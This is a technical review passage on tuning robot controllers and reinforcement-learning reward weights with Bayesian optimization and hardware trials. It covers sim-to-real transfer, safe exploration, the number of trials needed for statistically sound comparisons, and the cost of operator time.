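The robot, the igus Humanoid Open Platform, is 92 cm tall and weighs 6.6 kg. The gains set how strongly it corrects its balance by tilting its ankles and, in the larger search, by swinging its arms. The outer score summed the robot's unwanted tilt over a walk at 0.3 m/s, then added a penalty for large gains and a large penalty for falling. The baseline was a set of gains that experts had tuned by hand for the winning team in a 2017 robot soccer competition.

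The two-gain search took 126 trials, 20 of them on the robot, and reached a score of 9.3, against 13.77 for the hand-tuned gains. A simple random search with up to 25 real trials reached 11.04. The four-gain search took 301 trials, 30 of them real. In 15 test walks with each set, the new gains averaged 10.38 and the hand-tuned gains 16.28. The real robot never fell during the two-gain or four-gain search, because the simulations had already ruled out settings that caused falls, but it fell once during the random search.

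These scores probably overstate the improvement over the experts. The search minimized this exact score, including its penalty on large gains, and the experts did not. The experiments also switched off the robot's other balance corrections, which the experts' gains may have relied on. Even without the penalty, the four-gain result was 53% better than the hand-tuned one, so the penalty does not explain the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues report that their method becomes hard to use with more parameters.

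### When the simulator is wrong

A *prior* is a more direct way to use simulation data. The Gaussian process uses the simulated scores as its initial predictions, instead of zero, and each real trial corrects them. If simulation and reality agree, the first weights tried on the robot may already be close to the best. If they disagree, the search tries one set of weights after another that scored well in simulation but scores poorly on the hardware.

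To test the effect of known simulator errors, Rai and colleagues used their most detailed ATRIAS simulator in place of the robot and built two cruder ones to supply the data. The first simplified the gears, and the second also left out the boom. They then tuned a sensitive 50-parameter controller, running 50 searches per method. None of these trials took place on hardware.

With only the gears simplified, all three kernels built from simulation led to walking in every search within 50 trials, compared with 70% for the ordinary kernel. Simulated scores used as a prior also helped a lot. The results changed when they left out the boom:

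| Method | What it takes from the crude simulator | Searches that found a walking setting within 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kernel | nothing | 70% |
| Simulated scores as a prior | predicted score | slightly worse overall than the ordinary kernel |
| Map of pre-selected settings, with a prior | predicted score and a short list of allowed settings | 77% |
| Gait kernel | which settings walk alike | about 90% |
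| Neural-network kernel | which settings walk alike | 100% |
| Gait kernel with error correction | which settings walk alike, and where that is wrong | 100%, by trial 35 |

The error correction in the last row addresses a weakness of the plain gait kernel. If a setting walks in the simulator but falls on the robot, the plain kernel predicts that every setting that walks in the simulator will fall on the robot, including those the search most needs to try. Rai and colleagues added a second Gaussian process that learns the gap between simulated and real gait scores from the trials so far. Two settings then count as similar only if they walk alike in simulation and have a similar predicted gap. A fall on the robot now lowers the predicted scores of similar settings, while other promising settings remain open to the search.

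The map in the third row of results is their version of a method by Cully and colleagues, which found a working gait for a six-legged robot with 36 controller parameters in 12 to 15 trials, even when the robot was damaged. The method simulates many settings beforehand, builds a map of the best one for each style of walking, and searches only that map. Some of the maps made from the crude simulator contained no setting that could make the stand-in robot walk, so searching them could not succeed.

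### The Talos humanoid

D'Elia (2021), in *Automatic Controller Selection on a Humanoid Robot*, built similar short lists for Talos, a full-size humanoid. Its controller uses ten weights and gains to balance several goals, such as hand position, foot position, torso angle and center of mass. An evolutionary search in simulation produced two lists of 120 and 110 settings, each covering different trade-offs among a group of four training motions. Bayesian optimization then searched one list for a setting that suited a motion from the other group, starting from each setting's average score on the training motions.

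In most cases this search found a good setting within 20 trials, all of them simulated. D'Elia presents the low number as a sign that the method could work on the real robot. The search failed on one of the eight motions, touching the ground, because no setting on the list could produce it. For the dance, one version of the search found no good setting in 120 trials. Its starting predictions included the huge penalties for failed motions in their average, which made nearly every setting look bad and reduced its exploration.

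The real Talos performed two motions, a squat and a dance, once with hand-tuned settings and once with settings from the evolutionary search. D'Elia chose the search settings by testing candidates in a more realistic simulator. The best dance settings failed there, so the robot used the seventh best. The table gives the average position error of the hands and feet.

| Motion | Hand-tuned, simulation | Learned, simulation | Hand-tuned, robot | Learned, robot |
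|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squat | 0.149 m | 0.123 m | 0.064 m | 0.139 m |
| Dance | 0.177 m | 0.166 m | 0.118 m | 0.090 m |

The learned settings beat the hand-tuned ones on both the squat and the dance in simulation, but only on the dance when tested on the robot. D'Elia doubts the squat measurement because the hands barely moved and noise in the motion-capture system made up much of the signal. The hand-tuned settings had less than half the measured squat error of the learned ones, but the robot's hands shook more with them on video. D'Elia considers the dance figures more reliable.

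D'Elia concludes that settings found in simulation carry over well enough that a new robot model needs no further search. Two motions on hardware are too few to support that conclusion, and the thesis contains evidence against it. When D'Elia changed the simulated robot's weight by 10% or added a 5 kg load, the share of settings that let the robot perform a clapping motion dropped from 47.5% to below 2%, though for several other motions the share stayed the same or rose.

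The hardware evidence on controllers looks like this when the real trials are counted separately from the simulated ones:

| Study | Tuned on | Numbers tuned | Real trials per search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marco-Valle | Pole-balancing arm, squatting humanoid | LQR cost weights | a handful | Improved both existing controllers |
| Rai and colleagues, gait kernel | ATRIAS | 5 | 10 | Walking within 3 trials in 5 of 5 searches |
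| Rai and colleagues, gait kernel | ATRIAS | 9 | 10 | Walking within 5 trials in 3 of 3 searches |
| Rai and colleagues, neural-network kernel | ATRIAS | 9 | 10 | Walking within 6 trials in 5 of 5 searches |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | igus humanoid | 2 | 20, plus 106 simulated | Score 32% lower than hand-tuned, no falls |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | igus humanoid | 4 | 30, plus 271 simulated | Score 36% lower than hand-tuned, no falls |
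| D'Elia | Simulated Talos | 10 | 0 | Real Talos better on one motion, worse on the other |

### Falls and safe exploration

On a physical robot, a fall can break a part and end the experiment. A repair can also make earlier scores unusable because the repaired robot is not quite the same machine, as happened with the sensor on ATRIAS.

*Safe Bayesian optimization* starts from a setting known to be safe, then considers only settings whose pessimistic prediction, such as the model's mean minus two standard deviations, stays above a safety limit. According to Stenger and colleagues, a 2016 study by Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced the method to robotics by tuning a controller for a flying quadrotor.

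Suppose the surrogate from the torque example (signal variance 1, length scale 1, noise variance 0.1) is fitted to one successful trial with a standardized score of 1.0, and any score below −1 counts as a fall. For a gain half a length scale away, the model predicts a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The pessimistic prediction, two standard deviations below the mean, is −0.28, so the search may try that gain. One full length scale away, the mean is 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.82 and the pessimistic prediction is −1.08, so the search must not try it. The search may try gains up to 0.94 length scales from the first. If a trial at that limit also scores 1.0, the limit moves to 1.85.

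Each success thus lets the search move a little less than one length scale further. Rodriguez and colleagues set their length scale to an eighth of each gain's upper limit, so a safe search starting from zero would need about nine successful trials in a row to cross the range of one gain. It also cannot cross a region of bad settings to reach a better gain on the other side. It cannot begin without a safe starting point, because the pessimistic prediction is −2 everywhere.

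The safety also depends on the model being right. If the real score changes over 0.3 length scales instead of 1, the score at a gain 0.9 away has a correlation of only 0.01 with the score at the gain that worked, and the robot may well fall. This is a serious concern for walking robots, because a slight change to some parameters can make them unstable, as Rai and colleagues note.

Marco-Valle took the opposite approach and allowed the search a fixed number of failures. A failed trial shows where the limits are, and the best settings often lie near them. In numerical tests without physical robots, this search found better settings than existing methods that handle constraints. The acceptable number of failures depends on the machine and is higher for a 6.6 kg humanoid than for a 64 kg one.

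Safe exploration gives a guarantee for a setting of the reward weights, but the robot runs a particular policy, and training with the same weights under another seed may produce a worse one. Weights that were safe before may not be safe after retraining. The engineer can instead save each trained policy and test it in simulation, with pushes and slippery floors, before running it on the robot. This is close to how Rodriguez and colleagues avoided falls, and it doesn't require assuming that performance varies smoothly with the weights. It does require a simulator in which dangerous policies fall.

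### When new weights mean new training

Picerno, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning-Based Controllers from Model- to Hardware-in-the-Loop*, changed reward weights and retrained with physical parts in the loop. Their machine was not a robot. A policy controlled a valve that feeds exhaust gas back into a diesel engine, which lowers nitrogen oxides but can raise soot. Its reward was

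r = −f_NOx·m_NOx − f_soot·m_soot − f_boost·Δp − f_safe·Δω − F_fail,

where m_NOx and m_soot are the emitted masses, Δp is any shortfall in boost pressure and Δω is how far the requested valve speed differs from a safe one. F_fail penalizes crashes of the simulation or faults in the engine's control unit. The four f's are reward weights.

Picerno and colleagues first trained their policies entirely in simulation, then moved them to a test rig with a real engine control unit, turbocharger, throttle valves and fuel injectors, connected to a simulated engine and car. They had to adjust the reward parameters for the hardware. They had set the original weights through repeated tuning, starting from values in their earlier work, and did not use Bayesian optimization.

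One likely reason the weights did not carry over is that they only set an exchange rate between soot and nitrogen oxides. If f_soot is ten times f_NOx, the policy accepts up to 10 mg of extra nitrogen oxides to avoid 1 mg of soot. How much of each it emits also depends on how the valves and injectors respond, so if the real parts respond more slowly than their models, the same weights lead to a different mixture. A walking robot has the same problem when its real motors lose more energy than the simulated ones, because the balance between tracking and torque shifts even with the same weights.

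Continuing to train a policy from simulation, instead of starting over on the rig, cut training time by a factor of 5.9. Radulov and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they started training for new spoon shapes from the policies for old ones. If the speedup were the same for a walking robot, a 72-minute run would take about 12 minutes. However, a policy that starts from an old one may keep some of its behavior, so its score may differ from the one the new reward weights would produce if training started from scratch.

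### A full search on a real robot

None of these hardware studies runs the whole loop of proposing reward weights, training a policy, scoring it on a real robot and using that score to propose the next weights. The controller studies skip the training, and the engine study has no automatic search and no robot. Someone may still have run such a search. The review by Stenger and colleagues can't rule it out, because its 110 studies were selected for tuning parameters online on hardware, and a search that trains in simulation between trials might not fit that description. They recommend Bayesian optimization as an extra layer on top of learning methods, and they name reward shaping among the things deep reinforcement learning depends on. Their control engineering examples of learning controllers tuned this way are predictive controllers and a controller that seeks an operating optimum.

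A full search over reward weights could not use a simulation kernel, as controller studies have, because building one would take too long. Rai and colleagues simulated 20,000 settings for their smallest controller, which was quick because each simulation lasted 3.5 seconds. With reward weights, a policy has to be trained for each setting before its gait can be simulated, and 20,000 training runs of 72 minutes would take 2.7 years one after another. A neural network that predicts the gait from the weights would need the same kind of data.

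Combining simulated and real scores in one model works better, but the relative effort assigned to each has to change. Rodriguez and colleagues counted a real walk as five times the effort of a simulated one. With reward weights, both kinds of score first require the same training run. Scoring the trained policy in simulation adds little effort, so every candidate should get a simulated score. That leaves only the choice of which policies to test on the robot, which the model of the simulator's error can guide. A policy that does badly in simulation needs no real trial unless earlier trials have shown that the simulator is wrong about that kind of gait.

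Suppose an engineer fixes the tracking weight at 1, tunes the other four weights of the five-term reward and can do 30 training runs. At 72 minutes each, the runs take 36 hours, or about 9 hours on four GPUs if the search proposes four candidates at a time. If the ten most promising policies each walk for five one-minute trials, the robot walks for 50 minutes, plus resets. Those 50 trials are far fewer than the 310 that Rai and colleagues ran to compare their search methods. The schedule is inconvenient, though, because the robot has to be ready, in the same condition, every time a batch of policies finishes training.

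Fifty trials give a surrogate very little information about the effects of four weights, the simulator's error and the differences between seeds. The engineer therefore has to divide a small budget among more weights, more seeds and more walks per policy.

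## How many hardware trials a comparison needs

Fifty trials shared among ten policies give each policy five walks. If a policy stays up in four of five, its true success rate could be from about 38% to 96%. The number of trials a fair comparison needs depends on the kind of score, the size of the difference between policies, and how the engineer runs the trials.

### Pass-or-fail scores

A trial that ends in success or failure works like a flip of a weighted coin. With n trials and a measured success rate p̂, a *binomial confidence interval* gives the range of true rates that fit the result. Intervals built this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson version, whose limits are

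[ 2np̂ + z² ± z√(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²) ] / [ 2(n + z²) ], with z = 1.96 for 95%.

| Successes | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–93% |

Even 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the true success rate is above about 83%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

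To plan a comparison, the engineer chooses how often it may go wrong. The usual choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two equal policies, and an 80% chance (the *power*) of detecting a real difference of a given size. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, each policy needs

n = [ 1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)² trials.

For 80% against 90%, the two terms in the bracket are 0.99 and 0.42. The square of their sum is 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 trials per policy. With one-minute trials, the two policies would walk for almost seven hours in total. The same formula reproduces the 356 trials per policy that *Physical AI* gives for 60% against 70%.

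| True success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 20 |
| 70% and 90% | 62 |
| 80% and 90% | 199 |
| 85% and 90% | 686 |

Published studies rarely run close to this many trials. Among the robot-hand papers in Abuelsamen's survey that state trials per condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. Nineteen of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments give no count.

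A search can use fewer trials than a published claim, because choosing a good policy matters more in a search than proving it is better. With 20 trials each, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time will score higher than one that succeeds 80% of the time in 75% of comparisons, tie in 12% and score lower in 13%. An engineer who picks the higher scorer will therefore usually be right, although a significance test would rarely confirm the choice.

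These calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous running can make trials correlated. Forty walks on one warm afternoon therefore provide less information than the formula implies.

A search compares sets of weights, so testing only one policy per set also adds error from the training seed. Suppose the success rate is near 85% and varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (an assumed figure). Sixty trials of one policy then estimate the average success rate for its weights with a standard error of 6.8 points. Running 20 trials on each of three policies, trained with the same weights but different seeds, reduces the standard error to 5.4 points. The extra seeds don't help if the engineer intends to use the tested policy itself without retraining.

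*Mind the Phase* (2026), which compared families of walking policies, shows how much one policy can affect a comparison. In simulation, excluding one policy reduced the ratio of the families' average joint jitter from 2.23 to 1.43. On hardware, the jitter difference was not significant. Differences in tracking error were not significant in any setting, which, according to the paper, does not show that the policies track equally well.

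### Graded scores, pairs and early stopping

A tracking error measures how well each walk went, so it gives more information per trial than a count of falls. In *SHOES* (2026), a quadruped commanded to walk backwards at about 0.3 m/s reached 0.25 ± 0.03 m/s after its policy adapted on the robot to a pair of shoes. The original policy reached 0.15 ± 0.04 m/s barefoot. Assuming those spreads are standard deviations between trials, four trials per policy would be enough to detect the difference.

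Detecting a smaller difference takes more trials, but pairing reduces the number needed. In a paired design, the robot walks the same course at the same commanded speed under both policies, one right after the other. Slippery patches and a low battery then affect both scores, and most of their effect cancels in the difference. If each score has standard deviation σ and the paired scores have correlation c, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − c).

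Suppose two policies differ by 0.03 m/s in tracking error, and single trials have a standard deviation of 0.04 m/s. Without pairing, each policy needs about 29 trials for 80% power. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.8, eight pairs are enough. That correlation is an assumption, but the engineer can estimate the actual value from a few pilot pairs. If it is low, pairing saves few trials.

An engineer can also stop a comparison as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but not with an ordinary test. Checking an ordinary test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that allows constant checking. It works for any score between 0 and 1:

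1. Start with evidence X = 1.
2. Run both policies and multiply X by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old), where the r's are their scores and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials only.
3. Declare the new policy better when X reaches 20, or stop undecided when the trials run out.

If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the new policy scores 0.4 higher every time and ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by 20% per pair and reaches 20 after 17 pairs.

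Snyder and colleagues tried this on recorded trials from five robot-arm tasks, with up to 50 trials per policy on each task and 500 in total. A sequential test for pass-or-fail results, from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), needed 376 trials. Giving credit for completed subtasks reduced that to 286. On an apple-cutting task, the comparison was settled after 29 trials per policy with partial credit, but was still undecided after 50 with pass-or-fail scores. An older sequential method needed only 260 trials with the same partial credit, so the reduction came more from the graded scores than from the new test.

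### Forty trials, then 120

The drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues show how a small hardware study differs from one large enough to be conclusive. They compare a learned video reward with the simulator's completion signal rather than sets of reward weights, but the same statistics apply.

In a small study, the robot arm made 40 attempts with each of three policies. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 attempts (22.5%), the one trained on the video model in 15 (37.5%), and the one trained on the simulator's completion signal in 7 (17.5%). The 15-point increase from the starting policy to the video-model policy has a 95% interval that runs from a 5-point decrease to a 33.5-point increase. Luo and colleagues found none of the differences statistically significant. Even the largest, 15 against 7, has a p-value of about 0.08 in an exact test. There was also only one training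 run per reward, so an unlucky seed could have caused the difference.

The larger study, which produced the hardware results given earlier, used three training runs per reward and a different procedure. Luo and colleagues chose the main comparison before the first trial and ran 120 rounds. Each round tested the starting policy, one policy trained on the video model and one trained on the completion signal, in random order, so wear or a shifted camera would have affected all three about equally. A person reset the drawers to marked positions before every attempt.

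This study did detect a difference in wrong-drawer openings. The video model's policies made this mistake 14 points more often than the completion signal's, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0 points. Only the video model's policy opened the wrong drawer in 26 rounds, and only the completion signal's policy did in 9. The difference was also consistent across training runs, with 9, 11 and 9 wrong drawers in 40 attempts for the video model and 3, 5 and 4 for the completion signal.

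The experiment did not resolve the 2.5-point difference in success. The formula gives about 3,800 trials per condition to detect a difference that small, compared with about 110 for the difference in wrong-drawer rates. The same experiment can therefore be large enough for one outer score and far too small for another.

Luo and colleagues later tested policies trained on a corrected version of the video reward, and these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 attempts. The team did not run these trials in the same rounds as the earlier ones, so a change in the equipment could have affected the comparison.

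### A cost model

Two kinds of time go into a search, and they have different prices:

computing time = candidates × seeds × training time

operator time = policies tested × [ loading time + trials × (trial time + reset time + breakage rate × repair time) ]

The formula for operator time assumes that one person stays with the robot throughout, including during repairs. The policies tested are either the finalists alone or all the candidates, depending on the search.

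The table uses 72 candidates with one seed each and the 72 minutes per candidate that Li and colleagues measured for ANYmal-D. The other figures are assumptions: ten one-minute trials per policy, two minutes per reset, ten minutes to load and check each policy, and a two-hour repair after one trial in a hundred.

| Item | Simulated search | Real trials for every candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 86.4 GPU-hours | 86.4 GPU-hours |
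| Walking | 0 | 12 hours |
| Resets | 0 | 24 hours |
| Loading policies | 0 | 12 hours |
| Repairs | 0 | 14.4 hours |
| Total operator time | setup only | 62.4 hours |

Walking accounts for less than a fifth of the operator's time. The seven-day estimate for 10,000 trials on ATRIAS included only walking time, and adding two-minute resets alone would triple it. Using a rig to lift the robot back to its starting position would save more time than shortening the trials.

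Hardware testing also limits the speed of the search. On four GPUs, a batch of four candidates trains in 72 minutes, but testing it takes about three and a half hours. If an hour of an operator's time costs as much as ten GPU-hours (another assumption), the hardware work costs seven times as much as the training. The 62 hours also allow only ten trials per candidate. With a success rate near 85%, each score then has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

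### Can simulation stand in for the robot?

If a simulator ranked policies in the same order as the robot, the search would not need hardware scores, even if the scores themselves were wrong. The usual measure of this agreement is *Spearman's rank correlation*. Rank n policies by simulated score and again by real score, and call the difference between a policy's two ranks d. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

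A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. *Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measured this agreement for five policies that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It compared nine tabletop tasks in three simulators with the same tasks on a real arm. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The table gives the REALM results, with the policies lettered A to E and ordered from best to worst.

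| What the test varied | Order on the robot | Order in REALM | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | E C A D B | C E B A D | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | C A E B D | C E A B D | 0.9 |
| Wording of instructions | C A B E D | C E B A D | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | C E A D B | C E B A D | 0.7 |

REALM ranked policy C first in every test, which was wrong for the lighting tests, where E did best on the robot. SIMPLER had a correlation of only 0.2 for the wording tests but correctly ranked C first. A search keeps only the top of the list, and ρ gives no extra weight to mistakes there. The study therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation*, which takes the largest real performance gap between each policy and any policy the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies.

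Five policies are also too few for a reliable correlation. A simulator that ranked them at random would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The policies' ranking on the robot is uncertain too, because it comes from five real attempts for each combination of policy, task and type of variation.

Other recent measurements show closer agreement between simulation and hardware. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical scene with a neural network that simulates it, and compared the results for eight policies with a leaderboard of real trials. The rank correlation was 0.97 and the Pearson correlation 0.99, and agreement improved with more trials. The evaluation took 100 GPU-hours in total. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in simulation for three kinds of policy on two tasks. Simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, but the comparison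 between policies still held. *PolaRiS* (2025) also reports strong agreement, across six pairs of real and simulated scenes with 20 real attempts per policy.

Those results come from policies that differ a lot, but a reward search ends with candidates that barely differ. Suppose the real success rate equals the simulated rate plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the candidates' simulated rates have a standard deviation of s points, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real rates is s/√(s² + 25). Early in a search, with s = 20, it is 0.97. Among the best candidates, with s = 3, it is 0.51, because the simulator's errors are the same size as before but the candidates' rates now vary less than those errors. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) accordingly limits its claim to cases where one policy "substantially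 outperforms" another.

The search can make this worse by picking candidates whose simulated scores benefit from the simulator's errors. Retraining under new seeds does not correct this form of the winner's curse.

The candidates in a search are more like successive versions of one policy than like unrelated policies. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared versions of a policy saved at different points in training. On a toy-packing task, success peaked after 5,000 iterations and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and on the robot. The paper proposes using the simulator to choose which versions to test on the robot. Its 16 to 27 attempts per version were enough to detect large drops like this one but not small differences.

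All of these measurements come from robot arms, and the evidence for walking robots is thinner and less encouraging. Only one of the two simulated wins for D'Elia's learned settings carried over to the real Talos. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) ran one policy for a quadruped with an arm in two simulators. The robot swung from side to side in Isaac Gym, while its feet drifted in MuJoCo. Changing MuJoCo's friction settings almost eliminated the slipping and lowered the tracking error, but only by making the simulated ground unrealistically resistant to sliding. In both simulators, though, the policy tracked worst with the arm held low and best with it held high.

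Simulated and real success rates can also differ greatly for robot arms. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones at the same task. A search that relied on that simulator could have rejected an excellent policy.

### Three ways to spend hardware time

An engineer can leave the robot out of the search, test only a few finalists on it, or test candidates on it in every round. None of the studies described so far tried all three options on the same reward, so the engineer has to choose based on the costs and errors above.

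Scoring candidates only in simulation works well early in a project, when they differ widely and the simulator can separate robots that walk from robots that collapse. It also makes sense when a fall could damage an expensive robot. It is less reliable for making the final choice, because the simulator's errors may be larger than the differences among the best candidates.

Data from the robot can still improve the simulator before the search for reward weights starts. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) describe the common practice of adjusting rewards after each disappointing test on the robot, which "can be repeated many times without clear structure". They instead hung the robot in the air and recorded 20 to 60 seconds of leg movement. They then used an evolutionary search to adjust about 49 simulator parameters, such as joint friction and command delay,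 until the simulated legs moved the same way.

After that, a reward with only four terms was enough, and ANYmal's cost of transport fell to 1.27, 32% lower than with earlier methods. The four-term reward included a new energy penalty, so the reduction can't be credited to the better simulator alone. The recordings contain no footsteps, so they can't be used to correct errors in how the simulator models the ground.

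*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) compares the overall distributions of joint readings and motor commands in simulation and on the robot, without motion capture or matching the two recordings moment by moment. With less than five minutes of robot data, the method substantially reduced the robot's drift, even when a quadruped walked on two legs. The same data is useful for every later candidate, while ten trials of one candidate mainly inform the search about that candidate.

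**Testing finalists** on the robot suits most searches over reward weights, because the simulator is least able to rank those candidates. Testing nine policies with 20 trials each takes 180 trials, or about 14 hours of operator time under the earlier assumptions, compared with 62 hours for testing every candidate.

How to divide the 180 trials depends on the aim. Suppose the finalists have equal simulated scores, their real success rates are near 85%, and the simulator's error again has a standard deviation of 5 points. Choosing the best by real trials then improves the expected success rate by these amounts:

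| Finalists | Trials each | Expected gain over picking one finalist at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 3.1 points |
| 9 | 20 | 3.9 points |
| 18 | 10 | 3.7 points |

Nine finalists are a good choice for finding a better policy, but showing that it beats the current one requires a separate comparison with about as many trials as in the earlier tables. That comparison should include the hand-tuned policy and run trials in random order as in the drawer study.

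Testing only the finalists on hardware can't reveal good reward weights that scored poorly in simulation. If every top candidate relies on the same unrealistic grip, they will all slip on the robot, but the search will already be over. Including a few candidates with mediocre simulated scores in the hardware trials gives some warning. If one of them beats the top candidates on the robot, the engineer should correct the simulator and search again.

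**Hardware scores in every round** are worth collecting when the simulator ranks even very different candidates in the wrong order, because real scores can redirect the search while it still has training runs left. The robot should be sturdy and easy to reset, and the outer score should be graded rather than pass-or-fail. In the example, replacing ten pass-or-fail trials per candidate with three tracking-error trials cuts operator time from 62 hours to about 27, and loading policies then takes more of that time than any other task.

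A 27-hour search takes more than three working days, during which motors wear and someone may replace a part. The search therefore also needs to include a run of the same unchanged reference policy at the start of each session, to show whether the robot has drifted. If the reference policy's tracking error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 m/s overnight, the new candidates' scores are not comparable with the previous day's.
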